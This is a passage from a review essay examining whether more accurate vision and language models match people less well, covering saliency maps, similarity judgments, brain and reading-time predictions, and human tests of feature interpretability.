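The network DenseNet121 matched people's maps best, at 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 before the adjustment. The match tended to fall among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had a match of 22%, the same as a network that was only 63% accurate. People mostly chose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, while networks relied more on the surroundings. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than a single map made by averaging everyone's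 clicks, and that map mostly marks the middle of the picture.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of models in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. An adversarially trained ResNet matched people's maps most closely, explaining about half of the variation in them. The match dropped sharply among more accurate models, and they found a similar reversal in how well models predict recordings from monkeys' brains. Training data and method helped explain how well the less accurate models matched people, but not the more accurate ones, so it is unclear why the match with people dropped.

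Of the models tested, 111 were about as accurate as people on a corrected version of ImageNet, and only four were clearly better. Most of the drop must therefore have happened among models no more accurate than people. According to Olah's curve, however, models should still be getting easier to understand at that stage.

### Can gradients show what a model uses?

A gradient shows how the output responds to a tiny change in the image, which may differ from what the output depends on. Suppose a model's evidence for "dog" reaches its maximum once half of the dog's face is visible. When the whole face is visible, a slight change to it has no effect, so the gradient there is zero, even though covering the face could change the answer. If more accurate models reach their maximum more often, their gradient maps could match people's maps less well even if the models use the same parts of the picture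 as people.

Geirhos and colleagues note in the 2021 study that other researchers have found more meaningful gradients in adversarially trained models. The ResNet that best matched people's maps may therefore have done so because its map was clearer, and not because its features were more human-like. Both explanations may be true, since adversarial training discourages the use of fragile patterns, and stronger adversarial training increased shape bias in that study. But those models were worse at handling random distortions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

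Researchers also have to choose which gradients to include. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), a separate network compresses the picture before it reaches the classifier. The researchers changed how they calculated the maps so that this network's gradients would not dominate the result.

Noisy gradients probably do not explain the whole decline. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the decline remained when researchers shrank the maps by a factor of 16, which averages out much of the pixel-level noise. Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment without gradients. They gave 199 people just over half a second to decide whether each picture showed an animal. The pictures showed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that players of a similar game had judged most important, with noise filling the rest. They tested the networks in the same way and compared how quickly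 accuracy improved as more pixels became visible. Again, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less like people. This test used only 200 pictures and one simple decision, but it measured how changing the visible evidence affected accuracy.

The human maps and the measure of accuracy also have problems. ClickMe records what people believe matters, and people may recognise an object from cues they would not think to highlight. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet's labels contain errors and that some of the recent gains in accuracy may come from shortcuts in the dataset. In that case, the less human-like networks may not be as capable as their scores suggest. Linsley and colleagues used corrected labels, which reduce the problem of label errors more than the problem of shortcuts, because a background can help predict a correct label too.

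The mismatch may also extend to models that describe pictures in words. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares people's descriptions with those from a decade of models. In recent models, the only significant remaining type of error is relying on different parts of the picture than people do. This type reduced the similarity between human and model descriptions less than any other, so a description can sound right even when the model based it on a different part of the picture.

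### Removing fine detail

Jaini and colleagues had suggested that Imagen's human-like results might come from its training to generate pictures. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed that Imagen also shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. To test the role of fine detail, they blurred the test pictures given to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that does not generate pictures, without retraining the model.

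| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring reduced the gap between OpenCLIP and people from 0.15 to 0.06. Wolff and colleagues describe this as halving the remaining gap because they compare 0.06 with the 0.12 gap for Imagen, the previous best model. A moderate blur also raised κ for almost all the other models they tested, though too much blur lowered it again.

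The model's weights stayed the same, so it must already have been able to use the coarse shapes that people rely on. On the original pictures, fine detail often changed its answer. This resembles the case in which several faint cues together outweigh one visible cue, except that here removing the fine detail restored much of the human pattern of mistakes.

The blur also brought the model's accuracy down to people's, which raises the maximum possible κ, but this probably does not explain most of the improvement. Two observers who are right on 72% and 78% of pictures can still reach a κ of 0.84, far above OpenCLIP's 0.28. However, the published figures are averages over many kinds of altered picture, and the difference in accuracy may be larger for some of them.

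People might be able to use some of the detail that the blur removed if they had longer to look. In these tests they saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and human eyes pick up less fine detail in a brief glimpse. Wolff and colleagues built another filter from published measurements of human sensitivity at that viewing time, and it raised κ to 0.365, almost as high as the best blur did. They did not test longer viewing, partly because people would then make too few mistakes for κ to be reliable. Someone checking a model's decision could study the picture for minutes and enlarge it. They might then make out some of the detail, although enlarging the picture would not necessarily help with patterns as faint as those in adversarial examples.

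Wolff and colleagues argue that accuracy and human-like behaviour fundamentally conflict, because a model that outperforms people must use features they do not. Part of the conflict arises because accuracy limits κ. On these tests, the highest possible κ with people is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and this maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. But a model can also outperform people by using the same features more reliably, as a spell-checker finds more errors than a tired proofreader although both respond to the same letters. The evidence from OpenCLIP favours Wolff and colleagues' explanation, since the model's six-point advantage over people disappeared when they removed fine detail from the images.

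## Do stronger models organise the world more as people do?

Most people consider a cat more like a dog than like a candlestick. A model also represents some things as more alike than others, and researchers call the match between its similarities and people's representational alignment. They measure it against people's judgments, brain activity or reading speed. On these measures, more capable models do not consistently resemble people more. For image models, training data and training task affect the resemblance more than size does. Among weaker models, resemblance to brain activity rises with capability, but studies disagree about whether it then keeps rising slowly, levels off or falls. Larger language models predict words better, but their predictions fit human reading times worse.

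### The odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million such choices, made by 5,301 people about 1,854 kinds of object. Because people often disagree, even the best possible guesser would match only about 67% of their choices, compared with 33% for random guessing.

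A model can take the same test without answering a question. Researchers give it the three pictures, collect its representation of each, and calculate the similarity of each pair:

similarity(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose, for example, that a model represents each picture with only two numbers, with the cat as (4, 3), the dog as (3, 4) and the candelabra as (4, −3). As a vector, each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 for cat and dog, 7/25 = 0.28 for cat and candelabra, and 0 for dog and candelabra. The cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the candelabra is the model's odd one out.

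A model can label all three pictures correctly and still fail this test, because it can tell cats, dogs and candelabras apart without representing the cat as more similar to the dog than to the candelabra.

Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and how often it agreed with people (a correlation of 0.099). The number of parameters made no difference either. Networks of different designs trained on the same task agreed with people about equally often, even when their ImageNet accuracy differed a lot, while ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks varied quite a bit. The researchers found the same pattern in two other collections of human judgments, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

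Training data also mattered, most clearly after the researchers adjusted each model's representations to fit some of the human choices and tested it on new pictures. Models trained on images with text, or on billions of labelled images, then matched people's choices 60% to 61.5% of the time. The image-and-text models scored about the same although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more data would close the gap.

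The remaining gap may matter less than it seems, because the models trained on the largest datasets mostly disagreed with people about cases that people found ambiguous. When people's choices were likely to be very consistent, these models made almost no errors, even without adjustment, while models trained only on ImageNet still made many. All the models handled food and animals better than sports equipment or objects associated with royalty.

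These results count against the idea that models converge on human concepts just by becoming more capable. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which broad training data leads models to the distinctions people find obvious. Language models may follow a different trend. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites several odd-one-out studies in which larger language models, and those trained on more varied data, matched people better. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) finds that a language model with 70 billion parameters can predict people's choices about the same kinds of object, but is least accurate when people relied on colour or texture.

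### Three answers about the brain

Researchers also compare models with brains. They record neurons while a monkey looks at pictures, give the same pictures to a model, and fit a formula that predicts each neuron's activity from the model's representation. They then test the formula on new pictures. Many of these studies concern the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system where neurons respond to whole objects.

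Linsley and colleagues found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the activity of these neurons better, up to an accuracy of about 70%. At that point, the best models explained roughly half of the variation. Among more accurate models, the predictions got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons' activity no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

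An earlier study, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), suggests a reason. Recordings from two monkeys showed which parts of each picture activated their neurons. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and the surroundings associated with faces. In highly accurate networks, the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background instead. But each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the neurons came from regions chosen for their response to faces.

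The second answer is that resemblance to the brain levels off. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 models themselves so that they could vary size and data separately. They compared the models with neurons from four visual areas in monkeys, and with primates' patterns of confusion when naming objects. They fitted a curve to each, where C is training computation in units of 10¹³ operations:

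- **Behaviour:** score = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)
- **Neurons:** score = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

The behaviour curve approaches a perfect score of 1, while the neuron curve levels off at 0.48. But halving the behaviour score's remaining distance to 1 takes about 100,000 times more computation (2^(1/0.06) ≈ 104,000). Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Adding training images helped more than adding parameters, but only if the images were the right kind. Training on handwritten digits hardly improved the scores.

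In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a third answer, that better models resemble the brain more. They compared 594 vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and resemblance to the brain was 0.53, so accuracy accounted for about 28% of the variation in resemblance. For 36 language models, the correlation between resemblance and a combined score on reasoning and knowledge tests was 0.89. In both groups, the gains in resemblance got smaller as performance improved.

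The people in the scanner were looking at photographs, so the published version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* says the language results reflect a match with the meaning of what people saw. The results don't show that language models process sentences as people do.

### Why the brain studies disagree

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), the newest large comparison, uses eight sets of recordings from monkeys and humans. They include data from electrodes in monkeys' brains, human brain scans, and measurements of electrical and magnetic activity taken outside the human head.

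| Study | Brains | Vision models | Comparison | As models improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | Monkeys, inferotemporal cortex | Hundreds of existing models | Fitted prediction | Rises, then falls |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Monkeys, four visual areas | Over 600 trained for the study | Fitted prediction | Levels off |
| Shen and colleagues | People | 594 existing models | Direct, with no fitting | Rises ever more slowly |
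| Gokce and colleagues | Monkeys and people | The same 600, plus 12 existing models | Mainly fitted prediction | Rises, then levels off |

Species alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Gokce and colleagues saw resemblance level off in both species. The method of comparison doesn't explain it either. Shen and colleagues listed how alike a model's responses were for every pair of pictures, made the same list for the brain, and compared the two lists without fitting anything. Gokce and colleagues also tried measures of this kind and found weaker trends in the same direction as before.

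The range of models probably explains more. Suppose five models have accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and brain scores of 30, 40, 50, 48 and 46. The score falls after 70%, yet the correlation across all five is 0.78, because scores rise more among the weaker models than they fall among the stronger ones. A positive correlation across hundreds of models could hide a similar decline. Gokce and colleagues looked at their better models separately and still found a correlation of 0.67 among those trained on ImageNet. But they included any model with at least 40% accuracy in that group, far below the 70% at which Linsley and colleagues saw the trend reverse.

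Each team also summarised its results in a way that favours its own answer. Shen and colleagues report that resemblance keeps rising near the top of the benchmark, but the logarithmic curve they fitted can only rise. The curves in the two scaling studies can rise or level off, but can't rise and then fall. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues drew attention to the frontier of models that no other model beat on both accuracy and brain prediction. Along such a frontier, higher accuracy comes with worse brain prediction by definition, even if the two rise together across most models. Comparisons of particular models, such as EVA-02 with MobileNetV3, are better evidence of a decline.

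The most accurate models also differ between studies in their training data. The 600 models trained from scratch used at most 1.4 million different images, while many of the existing models that Linsley and colleagues tested were trained on far larger collections from the internet. If training on such collections causes the decline, the controlled studies would mostly not show it. Gokce and colleagues added 12 existing models, some trained on more than 2 billion images, and these stayed close to the predicted plateau. This is evidence against a steep decline, but 12 models are too few to rule out a gradual one.

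The ranking of models depends on which brain data researchers use. In a smaller comparison by Gokce and colleagues, an adversarially trained network did best on the monkey recordings, and a model that handles both images and text did best on human brain scans. *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that larger versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images, become more brain-like. On the paper's own measure, however, DINOv2 resembled the brain less than the smaller, older DINO.

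Together, these studies suggest that resemblance to people increases with capability among weaker models, but increases little or not at all among the best ones. The evidence that it falls among the best models is weaker and comes mostly from one group's work on monkeys.

### Better word prediction, worse fit to readers

People generally take longer to read surprising words, so reading times can be used to test whether a language model gives low probabilities to the words that surprise people. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave it after seeing the earlier words. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In early studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better.

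Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in newer models. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on the reading times of 181 people who read short stories and 10 people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted reading times from simple facts such as word length, then measured how much each model's surprisal improved the prediction. In every family, the larger the model, the less its surprisal improved the prediction.

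The larger models predicted too little reading time for nouns, adjectives and especially names, and too much for function words such as "might" and "and". A made-up example shows how the two errors can be connected. Suppose readers spend an extra 40 milliseconds on a rare name and 8 on "might". A small model assigns 10 bits to the name and 2 to "might", so a rate of 4 milliseconds per bit fits both. A large model was trained on far more text about the person and assigns the name only 5 bits. At 4 milliseconds per bit, it now predicts only 20 milliseconds for the name. Doubling the rate corrects the name but predicts 16 milliseconds for "might", twice the actual time. The best-fitting rate lies between the two, so it predicts too little time for the name and too much for "might", as Oh and Schuler observed.

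Later work supports this explanation. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation* (2024) finds that the effect is strongest for the rarest words, which larger models predict too accurately to match human readers. Models learn these words late in training, and larger models learn them better. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) finds that most models fitted readers best after training on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words). With further training, their predictions moved away from human expectations. Many of the early studies may have used models that were too small, or trained on too little text, to pass this point.

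The models are also unlikely to have seen the test passages during training, a possibility that *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) tested and rejected. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the same trend with brain scans in place of reading times. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), the models that best predict reading times behave much like simple models that count short sequences of words.

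In this case, greater capability does make a model less like people, because the skill that improves also causes the mismatch. But that doesn't make the model's reasons illegible. If a large model expects a name because it has learned who signed a treaty, a reader who looked up the treaty would understand the reason. Reading times reflect what readers expected with the knowledge they had, so they don't measure whether readers could recognise the model's reasons when shown them.

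### Do whole representations fit better?

Surprisal reduces a model's response to one number per word. Some researchers have instead predicted reading times and brain activity from all the numbers in a model's representation, and larger models seemed to give better predictions. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, repeated this with 25 models and found that predictions improved significantly with model size on three of five datasets.

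However, larger models also have longer representations, which ranged from 768 to 9,216 numbers in this study, and a formula that can draw on more numbers is more likely to include useful ones. Lin and colleagues therefore compared trained models from one family, Pythia, with untrained copies that had random weights. The fit also improved with size among the untrained copies on four of the five datasets. The improvement from training shrank as models got larger, and on most datasets it reached zero at a few billion parameters.

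Gao, Ma and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, which studied a different part of the model. A transformer's attention heads control how much it draws on each earlier word. The researchers used these heads to predict readers' brain activity and how often they looked back from one word to another. The fit improved as models grew from 774 million to 65 billion parameters. Further training to follow instructions made no difference.

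This may be partly the same problem, because the number of heads per layer also rose, from 20 in the smallest of these models to 64 in the largest. The team tested its brain predictions on sentences left out of the fitting, which guards against memorising. But Lin and colleagues' untrained copies also improved on held-out data, so a comparison with untrained models would be useful. Another explanation, from Gao and colleagues, is that larger models give less attention to trivial targets, such as the first word of a sentence, which readers don't keep returning to. Both conclusions could be right, since a model's attention might return to the same words as a reader's eyes even if the words it predicts poorly are not the ones the reader finds surprising.

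### When the wrong model fits best

Fitting models to human data can hide the differences between them if the fitting is flexible enough. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. They fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices by reweighting and mixing the numbers in its representations. They then used each fitted model in turn as an artificial participant, with as much randomness in its choices as in people's.

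Each of the 20 models, starting again from its original representations, was then fitted to the artificial participant's choices. The model that had produced those choices should have fitted them best, but it did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of choices to learn from. Random guessing would have picked the right model 5% of the time, so the method is informative, but more data did not remove the errors. Some models were selected too often and others too rarely.

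For a representation of 1,000 numbers, the adjustment has a million weights, enough to rearrange which pictures are close together. Avitan and Golan found that models whose arrangement changed most during fitting were harder to identify. Restricting the adjustment made models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human choices.

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that model size made no difference whether or not they adjusted the representations, so that finding doesn't depend on flexible fitting. Models trained on large datasets had a consistent advantage only after fitting, so that finding is less secure. However, scores without fitting can understate how well a model could match people. For example, a model that records both shape and colour, but with much larger numbers for colour, would score badly even though it contains everything needed to match them.

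Brain comparisons have similar problems. Gokce and Schrimpf found that some networks predicted the responses of monkey neurons fairly well before any training, so part of the score comes from a network's design rather than its training. Gokce and colleagues found that the number of pictures used to fit the formula affected the score more than anything else they varied. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) adds that a single accuracy figure can hide a mismatch, because it doesn't show which aspects of the brain's response the model captured.

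*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's evidence that people's similarity judgments depend on context and on the direction of the comparison. People may judge that A is more like B than B is like A, but the distance between A and B is the same in both directions. Some disagreement between people and models may therefore come from using distance as a measure of similarity.

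### From similarity to a single decision

A model can organise the world much as people do and still decide for a reason they would reject. For example, a chest X-ray model might represent each scan as a vector of length 1 and group the scans just as a radiologist would. Adding one more number to each vector, 0.1 for scans from one hospital and −0.1 for scans from another, would change the similarity between any two scans by at most about 0.02. A similarity test would barely detect this, even if the model based its decisions on that number.

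The model's final layer can still multiply that number by 50, which raises or lowers the pneumonia score by 5. If the rest of the representation never moves the score by more than 3, every diagnosis depends only on the hospital. If the final layer multiplies the number by zero, the hospital has no effect. The representations are the same in both cases, so any similarity score computed from them is the same for both models.

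A low similarity score also doesn't show that a model bases its decisions on features people cannot recognise. A model might place cats closer to candelabras than to dogs, perhaps because its training photographs showed cats and candelabras indoors, and still recognise a cat by its ears and whiskers.

Similarity in how models and people organise the world is better evidence about a model's features in general. A feature that responds to a group of things people already regard as alike should be easier to name than one that cuts across such groups. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) finds that vision models that match people's broad similarity judgments also tend to have features people can understand.

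## Can people tell what the features inside stronger models represent?

The most direct way to test whether people can recognise a feature is to show them what activates it and ask them to identify it in a new case. In tests on image models, people recognised the features of larger models no more easily than those of older, smaller ones. The features of recent foundation models were harder to recognise than those of an ordinary classifier of the same size, but the comparison included too few models to show whether greater capability was the reason. For language models, most of the evidence comes from automated scores with serious flaws and from measurements of how much internal activity researchers cannot yet explain.

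### Choosing the image that activates a unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine image models, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. A unit is a single neuron or a single channel of a convolutional network. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. The participant then chose which of two new images, one from each extreme, should activate the unit. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

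When the example images were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between models. No newer model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest in the study. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network Olah had found easier to understand than AlexNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but neither the more accurate models nor those with more human-like errors had more recognisable units. In a second version of the test, the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit as strongly as possible. People did worse with these, and their scores tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose.

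The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the test, in which the new images produced some of the most extreme activations in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. People could often recognise what activated a unit most, but they were much worse at predicting its response to less extreme images.

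The follow-up study *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) extended the comparison to 835 models by replacing the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. The program's scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with people's, and it correctly predicted which untested units people would find easiest and hardest. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). Much of the difference between models came from a subset of units that were almost impossible to recognise. Superposition could explain these units, because it leaves a unit with no single meaning to recognise.

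The same researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its score jumped during the first pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. Size, design and training data cannot explain the decline because they stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the network first learned simple cues, such as blue for fish, and later replaced them with more complex ones. This comparison comes closer to isolating capability than the others do, but it involves only one network, and longer training may have changed its features in ways that did not improve its accuracy.

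Other automated measures do not show the same decline. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) finds that smaller and less accurate convolutional models usually have less interpretable features, although transformers also tend to score poorly.

### Passing the test by elimination

A participant can choose the right image without knowing what the unit responds to. If the images that activate a unit least all show corn, and one of the two new images also shows corn, the other must be the answer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, reports an experiment that measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Guessing would then have given a score of 50%, but people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the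 transformer ViT-B/32.

The original scores for these two models were 83% and 80%, so ResNet-50 had seemed slightly easier to understand. Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's new baseline and found that the order reversed, with the transformer ahead by three or four percentage points. However, subtraction is only one way to correct for elimination. Suppose people understand a share u of the units and always get those right, and otherwise rely on elimination, which succeeds with probability b. Then:

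score = u + (1 − u) · b, so u = (score − b) / (1 − b)

This gives u = 0.23/0.40 ≈ 57% for ResNet-50 and 0.264/0.464 ≈ 57% for the transformer, so after the correction the two models are equally easy to understand. The older test therefore cannot show small differences between models. The automated version has the same weakness, because the program also compares the new images with both sets of examples.

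### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which people can't find the answer by ruling out a wrong one. They tested six vision transformers, of which two were supervised models trained to predict labels and four were foundation models. To reduce the effect of superposition, they tested sparse-autoencoder features from each model's last representation instead of single neurons.

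The researchers also tried to choose features that mattered to decisions. They trained a simple classifier on each model's representations, then used gradients to find the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer for each of 559 images, which covered a wide range of objects. These are probably decision features, but the researchers did not switch them off to check.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated it, with maps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Each click's score depended on how active the feature was at that point compared with the rest of the image, so a score is not the percentage of clicks that were correct. A click at a point of average activation scored 50, and a click at the peak scored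 100. For example, if activation was below average in 70% of the image and lower than at the clicked point in 91% of it, the click scored 50 + 50 × (91 − 70)/(100 − 70) = 85.

Another group wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used a separate model, CLIP, to measure how well each description matched the relevant parts of the nine photographs. Random pairings scored about 0.19. The researchers also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The final analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

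| Model | Training data | Pointing | Description fits images | People's descriptions agree | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
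| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on pointing and on both description measures. The ranking on description changed little when the researchers used whole photographs or other scoring models.

The pointing result is less certain, because it depends on how the researchers mapped each feature's activity. When they scored the same clicks with a second mapping method, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook the smaller supervised model. SigLIP and DINOv2 still scored lowest.

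### Does capability explain the gap?

Colin and colleagues conclude that the gap is not a consequence of the foundation models' greater capability. They compared the legibility scores with performance on three tasks and found no significant correlation:

| Task | Pointing | Description fits images | People's descriptions agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
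| Dividing a scene into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping the parts of one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. A measured correlation of −0.48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.93 to +0.54. On classification and scene division, all six correlations are in the direction expected if better models are less legible, and one is close to the threshold. The data therefore neither establish this trade-off nor rule it out.

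The foundation models were generally more accurate than the supervised ones, but they also had different training data and training tasks, and any of these differences could have made their features harder to understand. Testing more models might not settle the question if they differed in the same ways. The two supervised models are a closer match, and the larger one did better on pointing and agreement and about the same on fit. This is evidence against a simple rule that larger models are harder to understand, but it comes from only one pair.

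Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may owe part of their performance to "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. If they are right, a model's capability is connected to how well people can understand its features, at least for models trained this way. Nearly all the models were the same size, so the study does not show whether the gap would grow or shrink in larger ones.

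### Local features and broad categories

Two other properties predicted legibility better than task performance did. One was how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image. For a map of n pixels with activity values x, the researchers calculated:

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √(Σx²)) / (√n − 1)

H is 0 when activity is equal everywhere and 1 when it is confined to a single pixel. Models with more concentrated features scored higher on pointing (a correlation of 0.91), fit (0.99) and agreement (0.82). A feature that is active only at a turtle's eye gives people something definite to look at, while one that is active across both the turtle and the riverbank leaves them to guess what those areas have in common.

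Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea in their 2023 data and found no reliable relationship between how localised a unit's activity was and how easily people recognised it. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier analysis compared individual units while the later one compared averages for whole models. A difference between model averages need not appear among the features within each model. Concentrated activity may also be only a by-product of supervised training, and something else about that training may make the features clearer.

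The other predictor was agreement with people about broad categories, measured with the odd-one-out choices that Muttenthaler and colleagues used. It had a correlation of about 0.85 with all three legibility scores. A second set of broad judgments gave correlations of 0.6 to 0.71, which were not significant. Legibility was not predicted by agreement about fine differences, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third, or by relying on the same parts of an image as people do.

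Colin and colleagues calculated more than 25 correlations from the same six models, so one or two could appear significant by chance. The result for concentrated activity is too strong to dismiss easily as chance, but the result for broad categories is closer to the significance threshold.

### Confidence in the wrong description

People were most confident about DINOv2, although its features came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on fit. Average confidence varied little between models, from 3.38 to 3.68, and did not match how well people understood the features. An overseer who used confidence to decide which model was easier to understand could choose one whose features people understand poorly.

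One possible reason is that the example images can look very consistent without showing what the feature responds to. If nine photographs all show a stingray, a participant may confidently write "stingray" even though the feature responds only to its bulging eyes. That description would fit the examples but would not predict where in an image the feature is active, or whether it responds to similar eyes on another animal.

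Confidence was more useful for comparing answers about the same model. In the 2023 study, confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for almost all the models when people saw photographs, but for at most two when they saw synthetic images. Confidence may help overseers decide which of their own answers to check, but a new case is a better test of whether they have understood the feature.

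### Explaining the features of language models

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller language model. GPT-4 described each neuron based on passages that activated it. A model then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that most neurons scored poorly, while just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

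The method's scores also fell as the explained model grew, and Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the research, describes them as plummeting. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, and that some neurons may represent several concepts at once or a concept people have no word for. Only the last of these would make the feature itself unfamiliar. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, so its limits may account for part of the decline.

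A high score did not guarantee a correct explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even the most confident of these explanations had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concepts attributed to them.

Sparse autoencoders produce features that are easier to explain than neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), features from models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters scored higher than the models' own neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same kind of test on a model with 1 billion parameters and found median accuracies of 0.75 and 0.76, which the researchers describe as similar to the earlier results. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026)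 tested whether feature labels still apply when a text changes language, script or wording, and found the same overall pattern in models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. These results do not show the steep decline seen with neurons, so that decline may have occurred largely because neurons were the wrong thing to explain.

Tests with people are much rarer. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) looked at five short texts at a time, four of which activated a feature, and tried to pick out the one that did not. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They got more than 80% right for a third of the 56 features, and less than 30% for about one in seven. But the researchers were the only participants, and all the features came from one model with 135 million parameters. The experiment shows that people can recognise many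 of a small model's features without a written explanation, but it included no stronger model for comparison.

*The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (2024) started from the models' answers instead, and identified the words that seemed most important to each one. Removing those words affected larger models' answers more, so the method identified what larger models used more accurately. The overlap between those words and the words people gave as reasons was almost the same for larger and smaller models. Larger models therefore did not appear to use less human-like evidence, at least at the level of individual words.

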